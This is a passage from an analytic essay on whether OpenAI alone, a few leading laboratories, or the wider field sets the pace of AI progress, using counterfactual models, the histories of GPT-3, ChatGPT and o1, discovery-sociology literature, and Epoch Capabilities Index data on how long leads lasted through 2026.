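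Their example fits the view that OpenAI alone sets the pace at least as well as it fits their own view that a few laboratories do. If Anthropic and Google also held back until they saw o1, OpenAI alone made the difference, and the other two behaved like the rest of the field. The example supports the few-laboratories view only if Anthropic or Google was about to build something like o1 anyway.

A machine-learning researcher in the same discussion, who had given up advancing AI about ten years earlier, remembered having several good ideas years before others did, but couldn't tell whether they would have executed them well. If that experience is common, many people have good ideas but few can carry them out. Another participant thought that breakthroughs usually come from a small team whose direction was unpopular until it worked, and doubted that someone else would have pursued GPT a month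 later if the OpenAI researcher Alec Radford had not. If so, progress depends more on such teams than on the companies that employ them, and closing OpenAI today would have little effect on when AGI arrives, as long as these researchers found another employer who left them free to follow their hunches.

One person argued earlier, in 2023, that three companies might matter so much because their founders took AGI seriously when most researchers treated it as taboo and it offered no obvious profit. If all three shut down, there might be nobody left with the same conviction. Other businesses would keep building larger language models and would eventually reach AGI, but by a roundabout path that could take a few decades longer. The person called this a strong view, weakly held.

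Critics answered that the staff would found new laboratories, since many of them want to build AGI and would take their knowledge with them. The reply was that a good researcher may be unable to lead an organisation or raise money. Those who could do both would be spread across many small companies, each slower than the laboratory it replaced. They would also be seeking investors at the same time, just after three closures had reduced enthusiasm for AI, and investors might prefer projects that promised quicker profits than AGI.

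The critics thought this overrated how hard it is to raise money. Much worse companies had raised billions, they said, and Uber took more than ten years to make a profit. They also argued that dividing a talented workforce needn't slow its progress, because the break-up of Standard Oil, the American oil monopoly, had led to new drilling methods.

Events since 2023 have mostly favoured the critics. A group of OpenAI's staff left and founded Anthropic, which now competes for first place. Belief in AGI is also no longer rare, and chief executives and investors talk about it openly. But part of the reply still has force, because Anthropic's founders left together and included people who could run a company, whereas a sudden closure might scatter staff who had never worked together.

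If OpenAI alone closed, Anthropic and Google could hire its staff, who would not need to start new companies. A participant on Samin's page similarly argued that if Anthropic vanished, investors would go on paying for research and researchers would go on doing it, since the company is only a middleman between them. This would also apply to OpenAI today, though less to the years before ChatGPT convinced investors.

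### Why one closure is not a third of three

A simple model shows how three laboratories could matter so much more together than apart. Suppose AGI needs one more idea, and everyone searches for it independently and at random. Each of the three laboratories finds it on average once every three years, and everyone else combined finds it once every nine years. The average wait is one divided by the sum of the rates. With all three at work, the rates add up to 3 × 1/3 + 1/9 = 10/9 a year, so the wait is nine-tenths of a year. These numbers are invented, chosen to give a total delay in the range of the five-to-ten-year guess.

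| Leading laboratories at work | Average wait | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 10.8 months | None |
| Two | 15.4 months | 4.6 months |
| One | 27 months | 16.2 months |
| None | 9 years | 8.1 years |

In the model, closing one laboratory delays progress by less than five months, although closing all three delays it by eight years. Dividing eight years by three would overstate the effect of a single closure roughly sevenfold. The model leaves out any later work by the closed laboratory's staff or use of its chips, so the actual delay from the first closure would probably be shorter.

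Losing one laboratory would delay AGI longer if AGI needs several ideas in sequence. With three ideas, the delay is about fourteen months. So believing that no single laboratory matters much requires some confidence that few hard steps remain, or that the other laboratories would search much faster with OpenAI's people and hardware.

If OpenAI had never been founded, Anthropic would not exist either. In the model, removing both companies causes a delay of about sixteen months, compared with five for removing OpenAI alone. The delay would be shorter if their staff had made Google stronger instead.

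The participant who guessed five to ten years did think it would matter if any one of the three stopped, but mainly as a step towards getting all of them to stop. Another participant thought the remaining laboratories would carry on much as before if Anthropic stopped building AGI, while a third expected such an unusual step to alarm the public and the other laboratories' staff.

### The argument from smooth trends

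AI progress looks so regular that some people deny OpenAI is pivotal. If the best score so far keeps rising at the same rate while the record passes from one company to another, no particular company seems responsible for that rate. This argument fits the gradualism of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who debated Yudkowsky in 2021 and expected investment and capabilities to rise together without great jumps. The blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a similar position held by Hanson, that each technology provides the starting point for the next, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway.

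The steam engine is a favourite example. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted most of its fuel and could only pump water. Thomas Newcomen and then James Watt made large improvements, but it took a long time before an engine could move its own weight. Engines kept improving as each inventor took over from the last.

If no release ever stood far above a smooth trend line, then no single release delivered several years of ordinary progress on whatever the chart measures. But the line would be just as smooth if one contributor were responsible for nearly all of that progress. Suppose the best score rises by 12 points a year, and three companies take turns holding the record. Up to the day company A closed, the chart would look the same whether each company did its own research or companies B and C learned almost everything from A. In the first case, the others would lose very little when A closed.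 In the second, B and C would manage only 3 points a year without A, so a year later the best score would be 9 points below where it would have been, or nine months behind at the old pace.

A change in slope when a contributor joins, leaves or stops sharing its methods would be more informative, provided spending and chip supply didn't change at the same time.

### If OpenAI alone closed tomorrow

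On the wide-field view, OpenAI's closure would barely change the date of AGI. The runner-up would need hardly any extra time without OpenAI's knowledge, so s in the formula for the delay would be close to zero. The chips and staff OpenAI released would save the runner-up some time. The delay would be at most about as long as OpenAI's current lead, and could be zero if Anthropic is level with OpenAI. Developers outside the leading group, including the Chinese ones, would keep their pace, and would keep most of it even if Anthropic closed the following week.

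On the few-laboratories view, closing OpenAI would delay progress by perhaps a few months. Anthropic and Google would still learn from and compete with each other, and they would hire many of OpenAI's researchers. Chinese developers would keep their pace on this view too, but only because they could copy the two remaining laboratories. A second closure would therefore slow progress much more than the first. A third would leave the followers to rely on their own research, which is the basis for the guess of five to ten years.

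So OpenAI's closure would do little to show which of the two views is right, since both imply that its rivals would carry on much as before. It would be a better test of the claim that OpenAI sets the pace. If that claim is right, Anthropic and Google would slow down too, even with OpenAI's former staff and chips.

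## Whether others would have had OpenAI's main ideas as soon

If OpenAI's rivals depend on it, they should have reached its main results only after OpenAI had shown them how. The results people cite most often are GPT-3, ChatGPT and o1, and for each there is a record of who else was working on the same thing, how far they had got and when they caught up.

A rival that already had a result when OpenAI announced it did not need the announcement. If a rival produced the result later, the delay is probably the least time it would have needed without OpenAI, because people usually work faster once they know something can be done. The delay does not set a maximum, since a developer that copies a result in three months might have taken six months or ten years to think of it alone.

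### What was new in GPT-3

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, and all of OpenAI's GPT models use it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3's method as similar to GPT-2's, with "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters on every word.

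Other companies were building bigger models too. Google's BERT had about 300 million parameters in October 2018, and Microsoft's largest model had 17 billion in February 2020. That is a 57-fold increase in sixteen months, or a doubling about every twelve weeks. At that rate, someone other than OpenAI would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion parameters around November 2020, six months after OpenAI did. That date is probably too early, because each doubling costs more than the last and because GPT-2 had already influenced some of the other companies. Nvidia, for example, had based its 8-billion-parameter model closely on GPT-2.

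The extra size let GPT-3 learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. GPT-2 could do this only badly. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage in a conversation, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 and GPT-3 scored 85. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64% right with no examples and 71% with several, which beat models that other researchers had trained specifically for the test. It still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

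OpenAI also had a reason to expect that size would pay. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers at OpenAI, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, and measured each one's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text. When neither data nor training time was the limit, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N in a very regular way:

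L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant fitted to the measurements. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2, so the formula predicts a loss about 30% lower. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. The paper advised developers with ten times as much computation available to make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text.

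Even with the formula, OpenAI was taking a gamble. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why it held, and it didn't predict which abilities a lower loss would bring. Two of their formulas contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop-days of training (a petaflop-day is the number of operations a machine doing 10¹⁵ a second performs in a day), so at least one had to fail by then. They thought this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop-days, which is within that range.

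### Who else knew that size would pay

Baidu, the Chinese search company, had published much of this more than two years earlier. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) tested translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition, and found that in all four, error fell as a power law in the amount of training data. Better model designs lowered the error but didn't seem to change how fast it fell with more data.

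Then, in September 2019, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* covered model size and data size together, for language models among others. It appeared four months before OpenAI's paper. The two groups give different accounts of who was first. Kaplan and colleagues say it came out after they had finished their work. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), a later work from the other group, describes OpenAI as following with "very similar results" on a subset of the same problems, though at a much larger scale. Both accounts can be true if each group worked without knowing of the other, in which case this was simultaneous discovery.

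However, the papers did not all support the same investment. Kaplan and colleagues took the Baidu work to imply that data should grow faster than the model, while their own results implied that data could grow more slowly. The Baidu work might therefore have led a reader to look for more text, while a reader of Kaplan and colleagues would build the biggest model they could afford, as OpenAI did.

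OpenAI made GPT-3 larger than it needed to be. Revised formulas that DeepMind published in 2022 imply that a model of only about 15 billion parameters, trained on far more text, should match GPT-3 with about a third of the computing. Google had already spent about that much computing on Meena, a chatbot it announced in January 2020. So before GPT-3 came out, at least one rival had enough computing power to match it, and the finding that language models improve predictably with scale had been published. But nobody outside OpenAI had staked a large budget on a general-purpose language model because of that finding.

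### How GPT-3 spread

The fullest account of what happened next is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote in 2022 as a fellow there. He spent about 500 hours on it, consulted about 30 experts, 17 of whom had worked on large language models, and wrote case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. He classed seven of the nine as "GPT-3-like", meaning that they predict text, use all their parameters on every word and took at least 10²³ operations to train. Cottier warns that many of his numbers could be several times too high or too low, and that he is generalising from a few cases in one narrow field.

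These are the main models he found that came after GPT-3's publication in May 2020, including some from a wider survey alongside the case studies:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | Trained by December 2020, published December 2021 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | 204 billion | May 2021 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | 178 billion | August 2021 |
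| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | 245 billion | October 2021 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | 260 billion | December 2021 |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | April 2022 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | May 2022 |

Baidu published its scaling results in 2017, but its own model on GPT-3's scale arrived four years later, nineteen months after OpenAI's. Knowing about the scaling regularity was evidently not enough to make a company act on it.

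Gopher, the first model that clearly beat GPT-3, came seven months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. The gap between the models themselves was probably longer, about fourteen months if Cottier is right in guessing that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 by October 2019 and held the paper back. GPT-3 was only part of the reason DeepMind built Gopher. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on the project, said that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". But Irving had come from OpenAI, so even the work DeepMind did before the GPT-3 paper may owe something to OpenAI.

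Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 on purpose, 23 months after GPT-3. It scored about 2% lower on average across fourteen tests, close enough for Cottier to count it as equally good, and Meta gave the trained parameters to researchers who applied for them. The project lasted about 78 days, including 33 days of training. People sometimes quote the 23 months as the time it takes to copy GPT-3, but that includes the long period before Meta started trying.

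Waiting also made training much cheaper. Cottier estimates that OpenAI's final training run cost about $12 million (he is 90% confident that it was between $5 million and $33 million) and Meta's about $1.7 million, mostly because Nvidia's newer chips provided more computing power per dollar. Including experiments and failed runs, he estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $49 million and Meta $6 million.

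The price of computing held most developers back, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train such large models. But Google and DeepMind had the money, the engineers and the data. By Cottier's account, they lacked only the conviction that models like GPT-3 would be useful and that the gains from size were predictable. Iulia Turc, who had worked on language models at Google, agreed that the company could have built an equivalent before OpenAI did, but wasn't sure it would have been a priority.

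Cottier therefore ranks publicity first among the things that sped others up, ahead of donated computing and free software for training large models. OpenAI had tried to avoid publicity by making the paper deliberately dull and not publishing a blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% or 2% of their eventual peak for six weeks, until outside users began to post examples of the model writing working code.

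A participant in EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that set out to replicate GPT-3, objects that the group could have done so but chose not to. Sid Black, who did most of the work on its largest model, blamed a shortage of chips. The group relied on free computing from CoreWeave, a start-up, and had reached only 20 billion parameters by February 2022. Black put the chance that the group had the necessary skill at 40–50%. Cottier thought this overconfident, but put the chance that EleutherAI would have succeeded by that February, given enough chips from the start, at more than 20%. In either case, the open copy would have arrived only about three months earlier. The objection is a stronger reason to doubt that the 23 months measure how hard the job was, since it implies that volunteers could have done it but chose not to.

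### Without the GPT-3 paper

Cottier also estimates that if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor its scaling laws, another developer would have reached the results of one or the other within about six months, with a 90% range of one to eighteen months.

He started from how far ahead of expectations GPT-3 was. The average trend in training computing pointed to a model of that size 25 months later. The upper edge of the trend, where the most expensive models sit, pointed to two months later. A researcher at a safety laboratory thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in its direction about a year early. Cottier gave these figures weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

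0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

He then cut the eleven months to six because interest in large language models had been growing since 2018 and Turc hadn't found GPT-3 surprising. The result depends heavily on the two-month figure, which he read off a chart by eye. Without it, the average rises to about 20 months.

Cottier estimates both that another developer would have needed six months without OpenAI's papers and that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by six months. These estimates can't easily both be right. Gopher arrived seven months after GPT-3 was published in May 2020. If GPT-3 sped up DeepMind by six months, Gopher would otherwise have arrived thirteen months after May 2020. Somebody might have matched GPT-3 a little sooner than that, since Gopher was better than GPT-3, but there is no known sign of such a model.

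One of OpenAI's senior staff told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had delayed the paper for months and worried during that time that a rival would publish first. As far as anyone knows, the worry was unfounded, because nobody announced a comparable model for another year.

### ChatGPT and the chatbots nobody could use

Much of what made ChatGPT good was available ten months before its release, to anyone willing to use a tool made for software developers. ChatGPT was a large language model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers. OpenAI didn't invent the method alone, since the best-known early experiment, from 2017, was joint work with DeepMind. In January 2022 OpenAI began selling developers access to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained this way. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion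 parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

Several other companies had chatbots by then. Google had announced LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter model trained for conversation, in May 2021. It was fluent enough that in June 2022 one of Google's engineers publicly claimed it was sentient. In September 2022 DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF that could search the web and gave a plausible answer backed by evidence to 78% of factual questions. Anthropic has written that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research.

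So at least three laboratories had the same kind of system as ChatGPT, and at least one of them may have had a system of similar quality. Outsiders couldn't compare the systems, so it is hard to say more. Google's first public chatbot, Bard, ran on a small version of LaMDA. Many users found it worse than ChatGPT, and Google moved it to a stronger model, PaLM 2, in May 2023. This is some evidence that Google did not have an unreleased system as good as ChatGPT, although it did have PaLM, which was far stronger than LaMDA, and chose not to build Bard on it.

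Google's reluctance was partly a matter of principle. Turc said that ethical concerns were the main reason it hadn't released LaMDA, that her managers were worried about misuse, and that the company was sceptical of putting text-generating models even into its internal products. A company can keep such a policy for a long time if no competitor puts pressure on it to change.

Other companies released public chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, and Character.AI, a start-up founded by two of the people behind LaMDA, released its own in September. Neither drew nearly as big a reaction as ChatGPT. BlenderBot 3 was much weaker, and Character.AI offered conversations with invented characters more than help with work. The public would have got a chatbot without OpenAI, but it is less certain that one would have persuaded millions of people they could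 use it for their jobs.

Anthropic and Google both opened their chatbots to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. A model released that quickly was mostly finished beforehand, so the dates are good evidence that both companies already had the capability, but poor evidence of when either would have released it without ChatGPT. The timing of release affects the date of AGI mainly through the investment that followed ChatGPT, which depended on its release.

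### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. It published charts showing that the model's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each problem. It did not publish the training recipe, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Rivals learned that the approach worked and roughly how well, but they had to work out how to do it themselves.

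They did so quickly:

| Model | Developer | Date | Time after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 10 weeks |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 11 weeks |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 14 weeks |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 19 weeks |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 24 weeks |

Ten weeks is little time, but DeepSeek had already done some of the work. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it had published a reinforcement learning method for mathematics, called GRPO, that needs relatively little computing power. The method modestly raised a small model's score on a standard set of competition problems, from about 47% to 52%. DeepSeek later used it on a far larger model and let that model write at much greater length, and the score on a harder competition, the AIME, rose from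 about 16% to 71%. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek credits o1 with being the first to improve results by lengthening the model's reasoning.

Google's work went back further, to January 2022, when its researchers showed that language models do better on hard problems if they write out the steps first. Two months later, a group mostly at Stanford, with one member at Google, described how to train a model on its own written-out solutions, keeping only those that led to the right answer. In August 2024, a month before o1, researchers from Google DeepMind and Berkeley published a study of how best to use extra computing while a model is answering. The ideas behind o1 were therefore spread among several groups, much as the scaling results had been in 2019.

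None of this shows that the rivals would have built o1 at the same time. Google had had the first ingredient for more than two and a half years without doing so. The earlier work also may not have been fully independent of OpenAI. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a secret project called Q* that could solve mathematical problems, and the rumours that followed gave every laboratory a hint about where to look. DeepSeek's paper on GRPO came out three months later. The research behind it had probably begun before the report, but the rumours may have influenced DeepSeek's decision to keep investing in it.

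A long delay is less likely in this case than with GPT-3. In 2020 hardly anyone at Google or DeepMind thought a much larger language model was worth the money, but in 2024 all the large laboratories had huge budgets, were looking for a way to get more out of their models, and already had people working on reasoning.

### What lists of simultaneous discoveries can show

Sociologists have argued for a century about whether someone else would soon have made a given discovery if its discoverer hadn't. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They concluded that once a culture has the necessary parts, somebody will put them together. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Robert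 Merton went further. He argued that even when a discovery had only one known author, other people were usually close to making it and dropped the work when they saw that somebody had beaten them to it.

Merton argued that a genius makes many discoveries, each of which somebody else would have made before long, so it would take many lesser scientists to replace one genius. OpenAI could be important in this way. Even if others would have developed GPT-3, ChatGPT and o1, each after a modest delay, the company would still have mattered more than any one of those delays suggests.

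But a list of double discoveries leaves out the single ones. Ogburn and Thomas's 148 cases would be about half of the important inventions in the period they covered if there were 300 in total, but only 1% if there were 15,000. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. With an average of one hand per apple, the share of apples that exactly k people reach for follows the Poisson formula e⁻¹/k!, so about 37% get no hand, 37% get one and 26% get two or more. Chance alone would therefore produce some 260 double discoveries, even though 58% of the apples that anyone found had only one finder. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later fitted this kind of model to a longer list of real discoveries.

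The length of such a list also depends on what counts as the same discovery. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained that many entries lumped together inventions that merely served the same purpose. In the case of GPT-3, if the discovery is that error falls predictably with scale, then Baidu, OpenAI and the September 2019 paper all reported it. If it is that a model with 175 billion parameters can learn a task from a few examples, then only OpenAI discovered it, and anyone who showed the same thing later had already seen OpenAI's result.

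Selection can also bias the record in the other direction. If Merton is right, rivals who lose a race often leave no trace, so the record understates their number. A laboratory two months behind OpenAI with its own GPT-3 might have delayed its paper to add something new. Cottier thought this unlikely, because even with the delay it should have published within six months or so, and no laboratory did.

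For the date of AGI, how much later others would have had OpenAI's ideas matters more than whether they would have had them at all. Merton studied 264 cases in which people made the same discovery independently. The discoveries came within a year of each other in only about a fifth of the cases, and were ten years or more apart in about a third. So even if someone else would have had OpenAI's ideas, it could still have taken a long time. AI researchers now move much faster and publish much more than most of the scientists Merton studied, so a delay of decades is unlikely, but a year or two would not be unusual.

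### How many months for each result

All these estimates count from the date OpenAI made the result public. DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, and Cottier estimates that GPT-3's example saved DeepMind one to eighteen months. Adding the two gives a delay of 8 to 25 months.

The fall in price offers a rough check. By Cottier's estimates, the cost of the final run fell about sevenfold in two years, halving every eight or nine months. If the next most willing developer would have paid only a tenth of what OpenAI did, it would have waited about 28 months for the price to come down, which is close to the top of the range. The next developer might not have paid even a tenth, and people who think scaling could have come decades later are in effect assuming this.

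For o1 the minimum is about two months, based on when DeepSeek released its first preview. No one has published an estimate of how much time o1's example saved DeepSeek. Using the range for GPT-3 gives 3 to 20 months, though for the reasons above the upper half seems less likely for o1 than it did for GPT-3 in 2020.

ChatGPT needs two rows, one for its capability and one for its release. The low estimate for capability is zero, because an equally good chatbot may already have existed elsewhere. The high estimate is twelve months, on the assumption that no unreleased chatbot was as good, that Google caught up in May 2023 after hurrying for six months, and that it would have taken twice as long without hurrying. Google had held LaMDA back for eighteen months when ChatGPT was released, and without a competitor it could easily have held it back for another eighteen.

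| Result | Low | What the low figure assumes | High | What the high figure assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8 months | GPT-3's example saved DeepMind one month | 25 months | It saved DeepMind eighteen months |
| ChatGPT, capability | 0 | Anthropic's unreleased Claude was as good | 12 months | Nobody had an equal, and Google would have worked half as fast unprompted |
| ChatGPT, release | 4 months | Google and Anthropic would have opened theirs in March 2023 anyway | 18 months | Google would have waited as long again, and no other chatbot would have caught on |
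| Reasoning models | 3 months | o1's example saved DeepSeek one month | 20 months | It saved DeepSeek eighteen months |

The delay could have been longer than the high figures, because each depends on a guess about what somebody would have done without an example to follow, and that guess may be too optimistic.

These estimates also assume that OpenAI's earlier results existed. DeepMind had seen GPT-2 when it built Gopher, and DeepSeek had seen everything up to GPT-4 when it built R1. If nobody had founded OpenAI, each step would have started later and taken longer. The delays in the capability rows add up to 11 months on the low figures and 57 on the high ones. Those totals leave out the loss of GPT-2 and Anthropic, which would have lengthened the delay, and the hardware overhang, which would have shortened it.

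## How long OpenAI's lead lasts and what a short lead shows

GPT-3, ChatGPT and o1 are OpenAI's most famous results, so they may give a flattering picture of how far ahead the company usually is. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a fuller record, covering models from early 2023 onwards. For each benchmark in the index, Epoch AI fits a curve showing what a model of a given ability should score. It estimates the curves and the models' abilities together, and harder benchmarks provide more information about a model's general ability. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain was associated with roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR.

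### OpenAI's record on the index

The table lists every model that set a new top score between March 2023 and early September 2026, using scores from the later of two tables Epoch AI published in 2026. The day counts are calculated from release dates. The last column gives the days until another company's model scored higher, even if that model didn't set a record.

| Released | Model | Developer | Score | Days at the top | Days until another company scored higher |
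|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 | 352 | 352 |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 | 40 | 40 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.6 | 34 | 72 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 | 38 | 38 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 | 84 | 84 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 | 96 | 130 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 | 98 | 98 |
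| 25 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.6 | 22 | 22 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 55 | 216 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 | 58 | 161 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 61 | 103 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 | 42 | 42 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.1 | 23 | 23 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 | 56 | 126 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 | 28 | 112 |
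| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 | 49 | 96 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 47 | 47 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 86 to 3 September | 86 to 3 September |

(Epoch dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025. The table uses 25 March, when Google first let people use it. The later date would add six days to o1's lead.)

OpenAI held the top score on 1,014 of the 1,269 days, or 80%. Anthropic held it on 210 days and Google on 45. The count stops on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. The first four times a rival took the record, OpenAI took it back within three months, and both times the rival was Google, it did so in about three weeks.

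Most commentary on these figures stresses how short the leads have become. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that GPT-4 had led for far longer than any other model, with o1 second at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the leading model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. These figures describe individual models. In eight of the 17 changes in the table, OpenAI replaced one of its own models, so those changes don't show how close its rivals were.

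Counted only from OpenAI's newest record to the day a rival beat it, the lead lasted 352 days for GPT-4, 38 for GPT-4o, 98 for o1, 42 for GPT-5 Pro and 47 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The unusually long lead ended in early 2024, when Anthropic matched GPT-4 nearly a year after its release. All of the decline came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The figures since May 2024 rise and fall with no clear direction, so they don't show that OpenAI's lead is still shrinking.

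Counting from the newest record also makes the lead look shorter than it is. If OpenAI releases a slightly better model a month before a rival overtakes it, the measured lead drops to a month, even though the rival took longer than that to match OpenAI's previous model. The last column of the table avoids this by counting from each model's own release. The median for OpenAI's thirteen record models is 103 days. It took 216 days for anyone to beat o3.

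### How far to trust the dates

Epoch AI re-estimates every score when it adds new results, which makes some of these leads appear or vanish. In the table published with its July note, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro 154.7, so Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI's model after 56 days. In the later table, Opus 4.6 is a tenth of a point behind, and no other company's model beat GPT-5.2 Pro for 126 days. Fable 5 moved the other way, from just below GPT-5.5 Pro to just above it. The 56-day lead and the 47-day lead therefore come from different editions of the table. The long lead for o3 depends just as much on the edition, because xAI's Grok 4, which came out only 84 days after o3, had the same score in the earlier table.

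The margins are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI is 90% confident that GPT-5.5 Pro's true score is between 159.0 and 164.9, and that Fable 5's is between 159.3 and 165.8. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch, so an error of three points equals about eleven weeks of progress, which is longer than the 47-day lead being measured.

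Release dates also don't show what companies have in-house. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, 117 days before it released the model. Google therefore held the record in spring 2025 while OpenAI was already testing a model that would beat it. In April 2026, Anthropic similarly announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and gave it to selected partners before any public release. Anthropic may already have had a better model when GPT-5.5 Pro took the public record.

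On that day GPT-5.5 Pro was 5.8 points ahead of Anthropic's best public model, a gap equal to five months of progress at the usual rate. Anthropic closed the gap in under seven weeks with Fable 5. It could hardly have done five months' work in that time, so much of Fable 5 must already have existed. OpenAI's real lead was probably much shorter than five months, if it had one.

### The autumn of 2026

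According to the figures on Epoch AI's page *Gemini 3 Pro*, the best ECI score was 173 by late 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of 147 models when it came out in November 2025 and 55th of 240 about a year later. In the six months or less since Fable 5 in June, the top score had risen by more than ten points. At 14 points a year, that rise would have taken about nine months.

Which company leads now depends on the index. OpenAI and Anthropic were about level on the ECI in the autumn. When Astra came out in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis general index and cost about 40% as much per task. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI second with GPT-6.2 Astra.

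Google has released its Gemini 4 models quickly without taking the lead. Neon, released on 18 November, was only slightly better than Carbon, the model just before it, but cost about 17% less per task. In late October, Gemini 4 Argon scored seven points lower than Astra on the same index. Astra had scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in July, so if those gaps are comparable, Google's best model in October was roughly as good as OpenAI's in July. A lag of three or four months is about normal for a runner-up on the ECI, and Google has come back from one twice.

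### A more crowded field

A developer could lose its lead to one strong rival or to a dozen, and progress probably depends less on any one developer when there are more strong rivals. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) measured how crowded the top has become, using ratings from the blind-voting site Arena for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They used only the eight categories that the site reported throughout that period, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

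Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61% and the gap to the 50th by 66%. One company with many good models could produce this pattern by itself, but the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold. (A 100-point advantage means winning about 64% of votes.) The number of developers that might take over from OpenAI has therefore grown, at least as ordinary users judge them. Some of the narrowing may only mean that voters find it harder to tell good answers apart.

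They also asked whether developers improve most where they are furthest behind. For each new release, they compared the improvement in a category with the developer's gap to its best rival before the release:

improvement = developer's usual gain in that category + everyone's gain in that category that quarter + β × gap

The estimated β was 0.48 for the twelve developers with enough releases. Other things being equal, a developer that was 10 points further behind in mathematics than in coding would typically gain 4.8 points more in mathematics with its next model. β was positive for ten of the twelve developers.

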